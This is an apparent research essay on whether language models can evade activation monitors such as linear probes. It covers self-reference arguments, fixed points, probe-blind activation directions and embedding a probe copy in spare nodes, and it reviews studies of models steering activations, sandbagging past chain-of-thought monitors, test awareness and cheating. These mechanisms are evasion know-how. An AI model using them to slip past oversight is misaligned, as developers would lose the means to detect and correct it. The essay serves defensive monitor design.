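Defenders of the self-reference argument can accept all of this and still say that knowledge matters, because a model that knows the monitor knows where the monitor's cells lie. Suppose the coding agent is monitored only by the probe that recognises payment code. An agent that knows nothing about the probe and picks a project at random for its backdoor avoids the alarm half the time, while one that knows what the probe recognises can choose the web page and avoid the alarm every time.

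Knowing the monitor helps the agent use a blind spot but doesn't create one. If the developer adds the library log and checks the combination, no backdoored state looks like an honest one, so the agent couldn't hide a backdoor even if it knew everything about both monitors.

Mahran proves a related result about monitors that observe behaviour. A model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws can behave exactly like a model that draws only those distinctions, and the evaluator can't tell the two apart. The proof shows that such behaviour exists, but not that the model can find it. Mahran remarks that to imitate a particular target, the model must also know how that target's behaviour appears to the evaluator, which means it has to model the evaluator.

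Mahran discusses an experiment by Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Noah Siegel in which partial knowledge of a monitor somewhat helped models evade it. The researchers asked models to underperform on tests while another model monitored their written reasoning. The monitor approved 2–6% of the attempts that lowered the score when the models were unaware of it, and 16–36% when they had been told that a monitor would read their output but not what it would check.

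A model that misjudges its evaluator doesn't necessarily get caught, because its behaviour may match that of some other honest model. In Mahran's theorem, the model can give any reply it chooses. An activation monitor makes imitation harder because, to imitate a harmless model, the model would also have to produce matching activations while still doing the computation that the harmful act requires.

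## Whether self-reference can arise inside a neural network

The disagreement between the positions starts with whether theorems about programs apply to a language model, which is a network with fixed weights.

The code that runs a network is a program, so in one sense the theorems cover it. But to act as the contradicting program c, the network itself would have to compute its monitor's verdict and do the opposite.

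This argument uses fixed-point theorems and results on how hard networks are to analyse. Both are standard mathematics, but neither is about activation monitors. Applying them to monitors takes a further modelling step, such as treating the monitor's influence as a single score that feeds back on itself, and a real model may not fit that description.

### The order of computation

The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, computes its layers from bottom to top. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes how information moves between these layers. Each layer uses a mechanism called attention to read what the layer below computed for the current token and all earlier ones. Information can travel back down only through the token the model writes, which enters the bottom layer at the next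 step.

Suppose a probe reads layer 60 of an 80-layer model. The last 20 layers run after the layer-60 activation is final, so they can't change it or the probe's score. The model therefore can't use the current token's score to revise the activation that produced it.

The model could still contradict the verdict, because that doesn't require a loop. Layers 61 to 80 could compute the probe's score from the layer-60 activation, then produce a harmful token if the score is below the threshold and a harmless one otherwise. The verdict would always be wrong as a forecast of that token. This is program c within a single pass, since the verdict comes before the act. A developer could respond by reading the last layer, where almost no computation remains before the model chooses its token, or by also reading the activations that follow the harmful token.

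Earlier layers might also implicitly predict the score. Layer 40 can't use layer 60's output, but training could give it weights that tend to keep the later score low. This implicit prediction could be wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

A probe that reads one token at a time may also miss information that later layers use. Denamganaï points out that, for a model with known weights, one layer's activations for *all* tokens so far determine everything the later layers compute for those tokens. The current token's layer-60 activation is not enough, because layer 61 also reads earlier tokens and may bring in information from them that this activation lacks. A monitor that reads layer 60 for all tokens so far would have all the information that goes into the decision, but might lack the computing power to use it.

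### Loops through text and recurrent states

For a score to affect a later reading from the same layer, information about it has to return to the model's lower layers. In an ordinary transformer, that information must pass through the text. Tirosh and colleagues calculate that one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 65,536 bits. But a verdict takes only one bit, so this limit wouldn't stop a model from passing a verdict to its own lower layers.

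However, other monitors can read text. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any long enough chain of reasoning in a transformer has to pass through its written reasoning, where a monitor may catch it. They don't guarantee that people could understand what the model writes, and they accept that some dangerous acts may need little reasoning. A linear probe's score is a single weighted sum, so computing it needn't take a long chain of steps.

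Other designs build the loop into the network. *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (2020) describes a transformer that can process each new token using the outputs of every layer, including the top one, for earlier tokens. Tirosh and colleagues instead feed back the model's probabilities for up to 1,024 candidate tokens, along with the token it chose.

They tested this on a task that involves tracking five objects through a series of rearrangements. An ordinary two-layer transformer did no better than chance at 12 or more rearrangements, even with eight times the usual training. A two-layer model with feedback, trained with the help of a recurrent version, was right 96% of the time at 32 rearrangements. Their language models with feedback had at most a billion weights. If a developer adopted such a design at larger scale, deep layers could influence shallow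 ones without the whole message passing through the text.

### A score that depends on itself

We can describe the loop with one equation. Let s be the monitor's score, between 0 and 1, and let r(s) be the next score if the model responds to s. The score is stable when

s = r(s).

A solution is called a fixed point of r. This is a simplified picture of a monitored model, since a real response would depend on much more than the last score.

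Suppose the monitor returns only a verdict, 1 for alarm and 0 for no alarm, and the model always reverses it. The equation then has no solution, as with the machine that always lights the other bulb. If the loop runs through later tokens, each verdict depends on the one before, so there is no paradox. The verdicts alternate, and the monitor raises the alarm on every second token.

If r is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, it always has a fixed point. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so r(s) − s is at least zero at s = 0 and at most zero at s = 1. Since this difference has no jumps either, it must equal zero somewhere. This is the one-dimensional case of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

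For example, suppose a model lowers its next score when its last score was high, following

s = 0.9 − 0.6s.

Then 1.6s = 0.9, so the stable score is s = 0.5625. The monitor flags this score at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.6, so a fixed point can exist whether or not the monitor catches the model.

The path to the fixed point also matters. Starting from 0, the scores run 0.9, 0.36, 0.684, 0.490, 0.606, 0.536 and so on towards 0.5625. A monitor with a threshold of 0.6 that checks every token would raise the alarm three times before the scores settled below it.

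Some loops never settle. Let r(s) be 1.5 − 2s, limited to values between 0 and 1. The fixed point is 0.5, but a model that starts at 0.6 goes to 0.3, then 0.9, and then alternates between 0 and 1. This response is continuous, but so steep that the loop eventually behaves like the reversed verdict.

Real models are not perfectly continuous either. If the scores in the equation above were rounded to one decimal place, 0.5 would lead to 0.6, and 0.6 would lead to 0.54, which rounds to 0.5, so no score would be stable. The number formats models use are much finer, so the oscillation could be very small. A loop through text has larger jumps, because the model writes one token or another even if the probability of each token changes smoothly.

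### Lawvere's theorem

In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere proved a theorem that connects self-reference to fixed points. Yanofsky's *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* restates it for ordinary sets and functions. The theorem can also be applied to models.

Let T be a collection of models, and let f(t, u) be model u's answer when given a description of model t. Let α be any rule that turns one answer into another, such as swapping yes and no.

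1. Define g(t) = α(f(t, t)). This takes the answer that each model gives about itself and changes it by the rule α.
2. Suppose some model u in the collection answers according to g, so that f(t, u) = g(t) for every t.
3. Put u in place of t. Then f(u, u) = g(u) = α(f(u, u)).
4. The rule α therefore leaves the answer f(u, u) unchanged, which makes that answer a fixed point of α.

If the collection contains a model for every possible pattern of answers, then every rule α must have a fixed point. The rule that swaps yes and no has no fixed point, so no collection can contain a model for every pattern of yes-or-no answers. For a finite collection, this also follows from counting, since ten models can represent at most ten patterns, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer yes or no about ten models.

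Alpay and Alakkad appeal to the theorem, but its condition fails for models that always answer yes or no. For these models, the proof shows that no model in the collection reverses every model's self-assessment. In computability theory, a program that tries to reverse its own answer can exist because it may run forever without answering. A single forward pass always finishes, so a network can't avoid answering. A network that reverses the self-assessments of all the models in the collection has to be outside it, for example because it has more layers.

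Lawvere's theorem no longer produces a contradiction if answers are numbers between 0 and 1 and every rule is continuous, because Brouwer's theorem gives each rule a fixed point. Scott Garrabrant's *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017) considers agents whose output is their probability of taking an action. It asks whether there is a space of such agents in which every continuous way of responding to other agents belongs to some agent. Garrabrant noted that the usual diagonal arguments do not rule out such a space.

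A reader replied that an agent whose response is continuous can't play the game Matching Pennies perfectly. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if they match while the other wins if they differ. The best reply switches abruptly when the opponent's probability of heads passes one half, which a continuous response can't do. A model that always contradicts its monitor needs the same kind of abrupt switch.

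### Monitors that answer at random

Randomness can remove the contradiction even when programs query their own predictor. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a hypothetical device O that answers questions about programs, including programs that query O. Given a program M and a number p, O returns 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, and 0 if that probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random.

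A program can ask O whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above one half, and then do the opposite. Any fixed answer would be wrong, as with c and its monitor. But if O answers each way half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, and both answers are allowed. Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to prove that some O is consistent for all such programs at once.

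We can treat O as a monitor by letting 1 stand for a bad act and for an alarm. If the developer and the program send O the same query, they may get different answers, because O's answers to separate calls are independent. The value of p determines how often each error occurs.

| p | Runs with a bad act | Runs with an alarm | Misses, as a share of all runs | False alarms, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
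| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 1% | 81% |

At p = 0.5, O is right about the probability but predicts a particular run no better than a coin toss. At p = 0.1, O stays consistent only if the program commits the bad act in a tenth of runs, and few of those acts escape the alarm, but the developer gets many false alarms. If the program queries O with p = 0.5 and the developer queries it with p = 0.1, O returns 1 to the developer every time, so the alarm misses no bad acts.

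Fallenstein and colleagues prove that O exists, but not that it can be built. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to construct limit-computable strategies. A program can approach such a strategy through guesses that eventually become correct, but it may never be able to tell when they have. The post *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* proposes a version for programs with a time limit, which an ordinary program could compute. But this version could solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check, so it would probably take far too long to run in practice. The post describes its results as "super-preliminary", and a reader questioned whether its existence proof was rigorous.

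### The cost of holding a copy

A copy of a linear probe takes up very little space. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) uses the standard definition of a neural network, in which each node computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result. A linear probe with 4,096 weights has almost the same form, so a single node in the next layer could compute the probe's score, apart from the rescaling that many models apply between layers.

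The number of weights in a transformer's layers is roughly proportional to L × d², where L is the number of layers and d is the length of an activation. With 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, L × d² is about 537 million, or 131,072 times the size of the probe. Actual models of that shape have several times that many weights.

A monitor as large as the model is much harder to copy, because storing it exactly would roughly double the model's size. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) constructs a transformer that runs another inside it, keeping all L layers of the original and adding five. If the developer then builds a monitor as large as the enlarged model, the model's copy is out of date and the model has no room for a new one. A smaller imitation might agree with the monitor on most inputs, but the model could then no longer be certain of contradicting the monitor.

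The network's limited space therefore isn't enough to protect a small probe. But training would still have to put the probe's weights into a spare node, and the rest of the network would have to learn to use that node's output.

### Whether the copy would return the same score

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result can depend on the order of addition. The same model can therefore produce slightly different activations when it processes more requests at once or uses a different number format. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) measured how often this changes a probe's classification in three models with four to eight billion weights. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

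| What the probe read | Verdicts that differed between two runs |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.076% |
| 20th generated token, where the two runs had written the same text at every point checked | 0.15% |
| 20th generated token, where the texts had diverged | 12.9% |

With 32-bit numbers, changing only the number of requests altered none of the probe's 201,960 verdicts. With a common 16-bit format, the same change led the model to produce different tokens in 25% of cases by the 20th token. Khatri concludes that the probe is stable but the text it is applied to may not be.

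The study compares two runs of a model, not a probe and its copy within the same run. An internal copy would read the same activation as the monitor, so the text couldn't diverge, and only the rounding in the rescaling and the weighted sum would differ. The figure for the prompt is the closest comparison, and it suggests that an exact copy would nearly always agree with the original. They would disagree only on scores very close to the threshold, so a model aiming just below it would have to leave a small margin.

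Rounding would matter more if a model tried to learn its future score from a separate rehearsal. The rehearsal might produce different text, so its score would belong to a different answer. Safety probes may also be less stable than the probes in the study, because they face harder cases closer to the boundary.

### Directions that probes ignore

A model might not need to compute its score if it could use a part of the activation that the probe doesn't measure. In the earlier example with weights 2 and −1, the activations (3, 1) and (4, 3) both scored 5. They differ by (1, 2), and 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so moving an activation any distance in that direction doesn't change the score.

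A linear probe on an activation of d numbers is unaffected by changes along d − 1 independent directions. If a developer uses k probes and none is a weighted combination of the others, d − k such directions remain. With 4,096 numbers, that leaves 4,095 directions for one probe and 3,996 for 100. More complicated probes often have the same limitation. One type in Khatri's study begins by computing 256 weighted sums, so on an activation of 4,096 numbers it would be unaffected by changes along at least 3,840 independent directions, whatever it does with the sums afterwards.

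Two different activations can get exactly the same scores from every probe only if there is an ignored direction. If k equals d, the scores together determine the activation, so two different activations can't get all the same scores, though they could still get the same verdicts.

But a direction the probe ignores can hide a state that drives behaviour only if the later layers respond to that direction. Suppose these layers produce a bad act whenever 2a₁ − a₂ is above 1, which is also when the probe raises the alarm. Moving along (1, 2) then changes neither the score nor the act. Suppose instead that they produce the bad act whenever a₁ + a₂ is above 5. The activations (1, 1.5) and (3, 5.5) both score 0.5 and raise no alarm, but their sums are 2.5 and 8.5, so only the second leads to the bad act.

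We also can't determine by counting directions whether the model could produce the hidden state while carrying out the harmful act. A developer can make concealment harder by finding the directions that affect the harmful behaviour and probing those instead of all 4,096.

### Finite networks are decidable but hard to check

A developer might try to prove that no input makes a particular model misbehave without triggering the monitor. Checking every prompt up to a maximum length is possible in principle, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already gives 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens each.

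Sälzer and Lange show why a faster method may not exist. They ask whether any permitted input to a network produces an output in a given range. If a developer can express harm as simple conditions on the model's outputs, we can treat the probe as one more output and ask whether any input produces harm with a probe score below the threshold.

They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks whose nodes compute functions made of straight-line pieces. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of a "yes". NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and no known method solves every case quickly. A common kind of node either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero. The problem becomes easy once we fix which nodes output zero, but 100 such nodes give 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰. The problem remains at least as hard as any in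 NP even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) obtained similar results for transformer encoders, which classify a text instead of continuing it. They asked whether some input makes the encoder give a particular answer.

| Assumption | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Exact arithmetic, inputs of any length | undecidable |
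| Number of bits grows slowly with input length, inputs of any length | undecidable |
| Inputs up to a set length | decidable, but NP-complete or harder |
| Fixed number of bits, inputs of any length | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is a larger class in which even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. No method can solve every case of a NEXPTIME-hard problem in polynomial time. The last two rows are closest to real models, which have limited inputs and store each number in a fixed number of bits.

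As with undecidability, a particular network may be easier to check than the worst case. Finding an input that evades its monitor may also be hard for an attacker, but the attacker needs only one, while a developer who wants a guarantee has to rule out all of them.

Spinellis, a computer scientist, proved a similar result about viruses of limited length that mutate as they spread. Each generation tries one assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula and records whether any assignment so far has made the formula true. Predicting whether the virus will ever record a success requires determining whether any assignment makes the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem. The virus never uses its detector, so the difficulty doesn't come from self-reference.

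The difficulty disappears if the detector is allowed some false alarms. Spinellis describes a detector that flags every program with the virus's general form, including some the virus could never produce, and runs in time proportional to the program's length. A linear probe is fast for a similar reason, since it computes one score without proving anything about what the model will do.

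## How far current language models control their own activations

A network may have room for a copy of its probe, and its activations may have directions that don't affect the probe's output. But a model can use either to evade the probe only if it can steer its own activations. Two studies from 2026 measured how well models do this on request. In both, models strengthened a signal in their activations more easily than they weakened one.

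### Raising and lowering a signal

Kowalski and colleagues tested 25 open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging in size from 4 billion to 744 billion weights. They used the copying exercise described earlier, with 50 neutral sentences and ten concepts to think about or not, including bread, milk and lightning.

To measure how strongly an activation represents bread, the researchers recorded a model's activation when someone asked it about bread, then subtracted the average activation for 99 unrelated words. This gives a direction in activation space. The reading for each copied token is a weighted sum along that direction, much like a linear probe's score. The researchers compared these readings with those from copies made without any instruction, and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the uninstructed readings across sentences.

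Every model raised the reading when told to think about the concept. At the layer with the largest effect, the average rise ranged from 0.7 standard deviations in GPT-OSS 120B to 16 in GLM 4.6V.

Lowering the reading was much harder. At its best layer, Gemma 4 31B brought the reading 1.45 standard deviations below the uninstructed level, but none of the other 24 models lowered it more than 0.56 below that level. In six models, the average reading stayed slightly above the uninstructed level at every layer. Telling a model not to think about bread therefore mostly returned the reading to where it would have been if nobody had mentioned bread.

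Many models could also adjust the strength of the signal. The researchers asked for four levels of intensity, and in 11 of the 25 models the correlation between the requested and measured order was above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. Models could concentrate a concept near the end of a sentence, but they couldn't start or stop it precisely, and none could confine it to a chosen layer.

A model with fine control over activation strength could in principle keep its score just below a probe's threshold. Kowalski and colleagues raise this possibility but didn't test it. Their experiment gave the models no scores, and so no information about where a threshold might lie.

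More capable models weren't generally better at controlling their activations. Overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.059 for GPT-OSS 120B to 0.538 for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models in the study. Within most families, newer models scored lower. Training to reason might have reduced the ability, or the ability might have taken forms that these measures don't detect.

The ability seems to grow during ordinary training. Across checkpoints of two Olmo models, the score rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end. As far as the researchers know, nobody had trained any of the 25 models to control its activations.

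### What the monitors caught

Kowalski and colleagues then applied four types of monitor to the recorded activations. The first was a set of linear probes, one for each concept. The researchers set each probe's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 1% of the uninstructed copies. The second was the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. The third was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. The fourth was a natural language autoencoder, which explains an activation in English.

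| Monitor | What counts as detection | Instruction to think about the concept | Instruction not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (9 models) | score above the threshold | nearly all copies, except in the two newest architectures | 5–21% of copies |
| Jacobian lens (13 models) | concept among the top ten words | 76–99% of copies in nine models | under 10% in eleven models |
| Natural language autoencoder (Gemma 3 27B) | explanation names the concept | 32% of copies | none of 500 |

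The activation oracle showed the same pattern. When the model was told not to think about the concept, the oracle's confidence that the model was thinking about it stayed at or near the level measured without any instruction.

The probes' detection rate of 5–21% was well above their 1% false-alarm rate, so some trace of the concept remained. Kowalski and colleagues call this trace a "white bear" residue, after a psychology experiment in which people tried not to think of a white bear. It was strongest on punctuation and on words like "the", which may leave a model more spare capacity than words with more content.

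Over a long task, detections of a weak trace could add up, as false alarms do. If detections on separate sentences were independent, a probe that caught 5–21% of sentences would flag at least one of ten sentences 40–90% of the time, while false alarms alone would do so about 10% of the time. Real detections are probably not independent, because whatever lets a model evade the probe on one sentence may also help it on the next.

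### A missing thought or a hidden one

A model can copy a sentence about a crowded bus without thinking about bread, so a low reading for bread may mean that it wasn't thinking about bread and the monitor made no error. Evading a monitor while writing malicious code is harder, because the model has to do the computation that produces the code.

In another experiment, Gemma 3 27B factored polynomials, a harder task than copying, while following an instruction to think about an unrelated concept. As the problems became harder, its accuracy fell from 96% to 11%. The reading for that concept stayed raised, although the effect was no longer clearly above zero on the hardest problems. Following the instruction didn't reduce accuracy. So this model could produce an extra signal while working, but the experiment didn't test whether it could remove a signal that the work produced.

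Kowalski and colleagues also point out that the instruction to suppress the concept is in the prompt, so any monitor that reads the transcript would notice it. A model acting on its own initiative would leave no such instruction, but it would have to decide what to suppress.

They also note that they didn't fine-tune the models or search for better instructions, so the results are a lower bound on what the models can do. Production systems often allow far fewer false alarms than 1%, which also makes evasion easier. But evasion could be harder in practice for two other reasons they give. The monitors hadn't been trained against evasion, as a company might train one before using it, and a model may represent deception in a more spread-out way than bread, which could make it harder to control.

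### Control or a choice of words

In neurofeedback experiments, people are shown a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. People have learned to control even a single neuron this way. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* applies the method to ten open-weight models with 9 to 32 billion weights. Each model tries to raise or lower a score computed from its activations on a sentence, and receives the new score after every turn.

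Earlier experiments reached conflicting results. Ji-An Li and colleagues found that models could write sentences whose activations matched a requested label. Koshiro Aoki and colleagues objected that a model could do this by learning from examples which sentences get which label, without any access to its own activations. When they made models repeat a fixed sentence, they found no reliable control over the activations.

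The neurofeedback study separates the two explanations by pairing a *writer* model, which chooses the sentences, with a *subject* model, whose activations determine the score. If access to its own activations helps a model choose sentences, the model should move its own score further than an equally skilled outside writer can. The researchers used 42 different scores, most of them designed to be hard to guess from the text, and scaled each so that 98% of reference sentences fell within a 100-point range. They also ran sessions with random scores so they could subtract changes unrelated to the feedback.

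By the twentieth turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. The other three models in the experiment moved theirs by no more than one point. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so their success came at least partly from learning which sentences moved the score. The researchers found no sign that access to its own activations had helped either model.

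In the next experiment, the researchers inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn, so the model could affect the score only through how it processed that sentence. They then measured how much the score differed between sessions with an instruction to raise it and sessions with an instruction to lower it.

| Model | Gap after 30 turns, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.8 |
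| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.4 |
| Seven other models | within 0.2 of zero |

Most of the apparent control depended on choosing sentences, and only three models still showed any without that choice. Their remaining control was about a tenth as large, and the study doesn't establish how they produced it. Explaining how the score was computed, which amounts to giving the models partial knowledge of the monitor's design, made no difference to the two Qwen models. Gemma's effect on the last turn appeared only with the explanation.

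### Sentences that a probe already flags

Eight of the models then tried to influence safety probes for six concepts, including deceptiveness, truthfulness and immoral actions. The researchers chose fixed sentences that each probe already flagged, such as a false statement for the truthfulness probe. This test is closer to evasion than the bread experiment because the sentence itself produces the signal that the model has to reduce.

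On average over the six probes, no model lowered the score when instructed to. Qwen3.5-27B's score rose under both instructions, but it rose about one point more when the model was told to raise it than when told to lower it. This gap appeared only when the model had not been told what the probe detected. In three other models, the instruction to lower the score tended to raise it slightly, mostly when the models knew what the probe detected. Letting the models reason in writing before each sentence did not give them lasting control either.

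The probes' scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. The growing conversation therefore changed the scores far more than any deliberate effort did. A probe can be unreliable in a long conversation even if the model isn't trying to influence it.

The neurofeedback study tested models under unusually favourable conditions, since a deployed model rarely receives a score after every sentence. Its negative results are therefore fairly strong evidence of limits on these models' control, though larger models may have more. The probes also varied in accuracy, and those for deceptiveness, the concept most relevant to a model that misleads its developers, were the least accurate.

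Both studies left the models' weights unchanged. The neurofeedback study describes other work in which models fine-tuned to evade probes succeeded, even against probes not used in their training. Replacing a probe that a model has learned to evade is therefore a less reliable defense, because the new probe may fail too. But in these cases a person chose evasion as the goal and changed the weights to achieve it.

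### Knowing about a test and knowing the monitor

A model can suspect that it is in a test without knowing anything about the monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), is mainly about monitors that are themselves AI systems and read an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI concludes that several of the properties that make such monitors work are weakening. In the technical report behind the piece, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

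According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. This doesn't show that it can tell a test from real use, since it might suspect a test just as often with real users. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. That is a belief about the monitor and what it reads, but it is much less than having a copy of the monitor or receiving its verdicts.

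Knowing what a test measures may matter more than knowing that it is a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective changed the rate substantially, and telling it an incorrect objective changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

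A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 seems to contradict this, but the evidence is weak. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs in one test environment, but in only 7% when a line added to the prompt described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about the test, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

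A model's awareness that it is being tested can show up in its internal states. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, readouts of the model's internal states linked this awareness to a concrete choice the model made. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

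Knowing that a monitor exists has affected what models write. In the experiment by Chloe Li and colleagues that Mahran discusses, models that underperformed on purpose got past a chain-of-thought monitor more often when they knew about it, although it still caught most of their attempts. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew about a monitor. In the neurofeedback experiments, by contrast, knowing what a probe detected didn't help models lower its score. A model that knows about a text monitor can choose different words, but the models in the neurofeedback experiments had no comparable way to choose their activations.

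### Ability, training and initiative

The two activation studies didn't test whether a deployed model would start hiding from its monitor on its own. Instructing a model to suppress a concept tests only whether it can, and fine-tuning shows only what people can train it to do. AISI's tests of written reasoning have a similar limit. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when asked, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

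None of these experiments carries out the diagonal argument either, which requires a model to work out its monitor's verdict and then do the opposite. In the bread experiment, the model receives no verdict and can't choose what to do. In the fixed-sentence experiments, it receives scores, but the researchers have already decided what it will write, so it can't contradict a forecast of its behaviour.

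A direct test would need a monitoring probe that predicts the model's next action and a model that tries to act against the prediction. If the model were given the prediction first, success would show little, because a simple circuit can reverse a prediction. A more informative test would give the model the probe's weights and require it to compute the prediction itself.

Newer models can do more of this kind of work without writing it down. In AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. But a model also needs access to its own activations to apply a probe's weights to them, and the neurofeedback experiments showed no sign that models could use such access to choose better sentences.

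## Which monitor designs remove a premise of the argument

The models in those experiments had little control over their activations, but later models may have more. A developer can prepare for this by choosing a monitor that is hard to contradict however skilled the model is. To contradict a monitor on purpose, a model needs five things:

- access: it receives the verdict or has what it needs to compute it
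- time: it has the verdict before it must act
- accuracy: the verdict it works out is exactly the one the monitor returns
- freedom: it can still choose the opposite act
- a fixed monitor: the developer doesn't replace the monitor in the meantime

Removing any one of the argument's premises blocks the contradiction, but it gives the monitor no new evidence. A monitor that no model can contradict may therefore still miss bad acts.

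| Design | What the model loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with a larger computing budget | time | computation and delay |
| Verdicts kept from the model and its training | access | a useful training signal |
| Monitor fitted after the weights are frozen | a fixed monitor | new labelled data for each model |
| Secret random draw from a pool | accuracy | several monitors to build and test |
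| Cheap probe backed by a classifier | time, but only in escalated cases | running the classifier on some traffic |
| System built from verified parts | freedom | a less useful system |

### More computing power for the monitor

A monitor with enough computing power can simulate a model until it acts, which leaves the model no time to work out the monitor's forecast. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, point out that this leads to a regress, because establishing a property of one computer takes a much larger computer, and checking that computer takes an even larger one. Developers can stop the regress if they have another reason to trust the monitor. That is easy for a probe with a few thousand weights, but a monitor as large as the model it watches might itself misbehave.

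Smaller increases in the monitor's computation can help too. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes prompted probing, which uses extra computation during monitoring to improve on a plain linear probe.

However, a monitor that uses more computation doesn't always detect more. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared a probe with language models that read the text. The probe has about 350,000 weights and reads one layer of Beam, a model from Reflection AI. The researchers set each monitor's thresholds to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model from Moonshot, caught 72.7%.

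These figures overstate the probe's lead, partly because it also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% against 7.2%. When whole conversations were counted instead of passages, the probe caught 94.1% of the harmful ones and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%. The language models did better than the probe on single requests when few false alarms were allowed.

Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model, while the probe was trained on more than a million labelled passages. Labelling was slow because a language model had to answer a series of questions about each passage. Reflection AI therefore did much of the computation before deployment. This makes the probe more accurate, but the model still has time to compute it because the finished probe is small.

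Even a small probe causes some delay if the system holds back each token until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured a 4.8% drop in output with 64 users at once and the probe sharing a chip with the model, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the drop to 0.6%.

### Verdicts kept from the model

A model that has no copy of its monitor and never sees its verdicts has no verdict to contradict. *Sharing The Secret* (2026) describes a cryptographic protocol in which the monitored system learns nothing about the monitor's rules or internal state beyond what the sequence of alarms implies. The proof assumes that every computer follows the protocol, though some may try to learn more from the messages they receive.

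The alarms are an exception, because stopping an answer reveals the verdict to the model. One verdict carries at most one bit, but ten verdicts can distinguish up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. A developer can avoid this leak by recording alarms without stopping answers, but then the monitor no longer prevents the act. How much a model learns also depends on its memory. A chatbot with frozen weights loses the information when the conversation ends, while an agent that keeps notes between tasks could collect verdicts for months.

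Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks by an automated attacker that had never received feedback from the probe. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alarm fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one attempt still succeeded without an alarm, down from 77 before monitoring. These figures apply to a hidden monitor, and an attacker who could see its verdicts might concentrate on the attempts that got through.

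Partial secrecy can also help. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) studies attacks on the measurements used to control mobile phone networks. If the attacker's model of the network is slightly wrong, the manipulation also shows up in measurements the attacker doesn't control. According to the paper, this is a genuine but probabilistic defence, because the size of the effect varies greatly from case to case. A model with only an estimate of its probe's weights may likewise have some chance of evading the probe, but no certainty.

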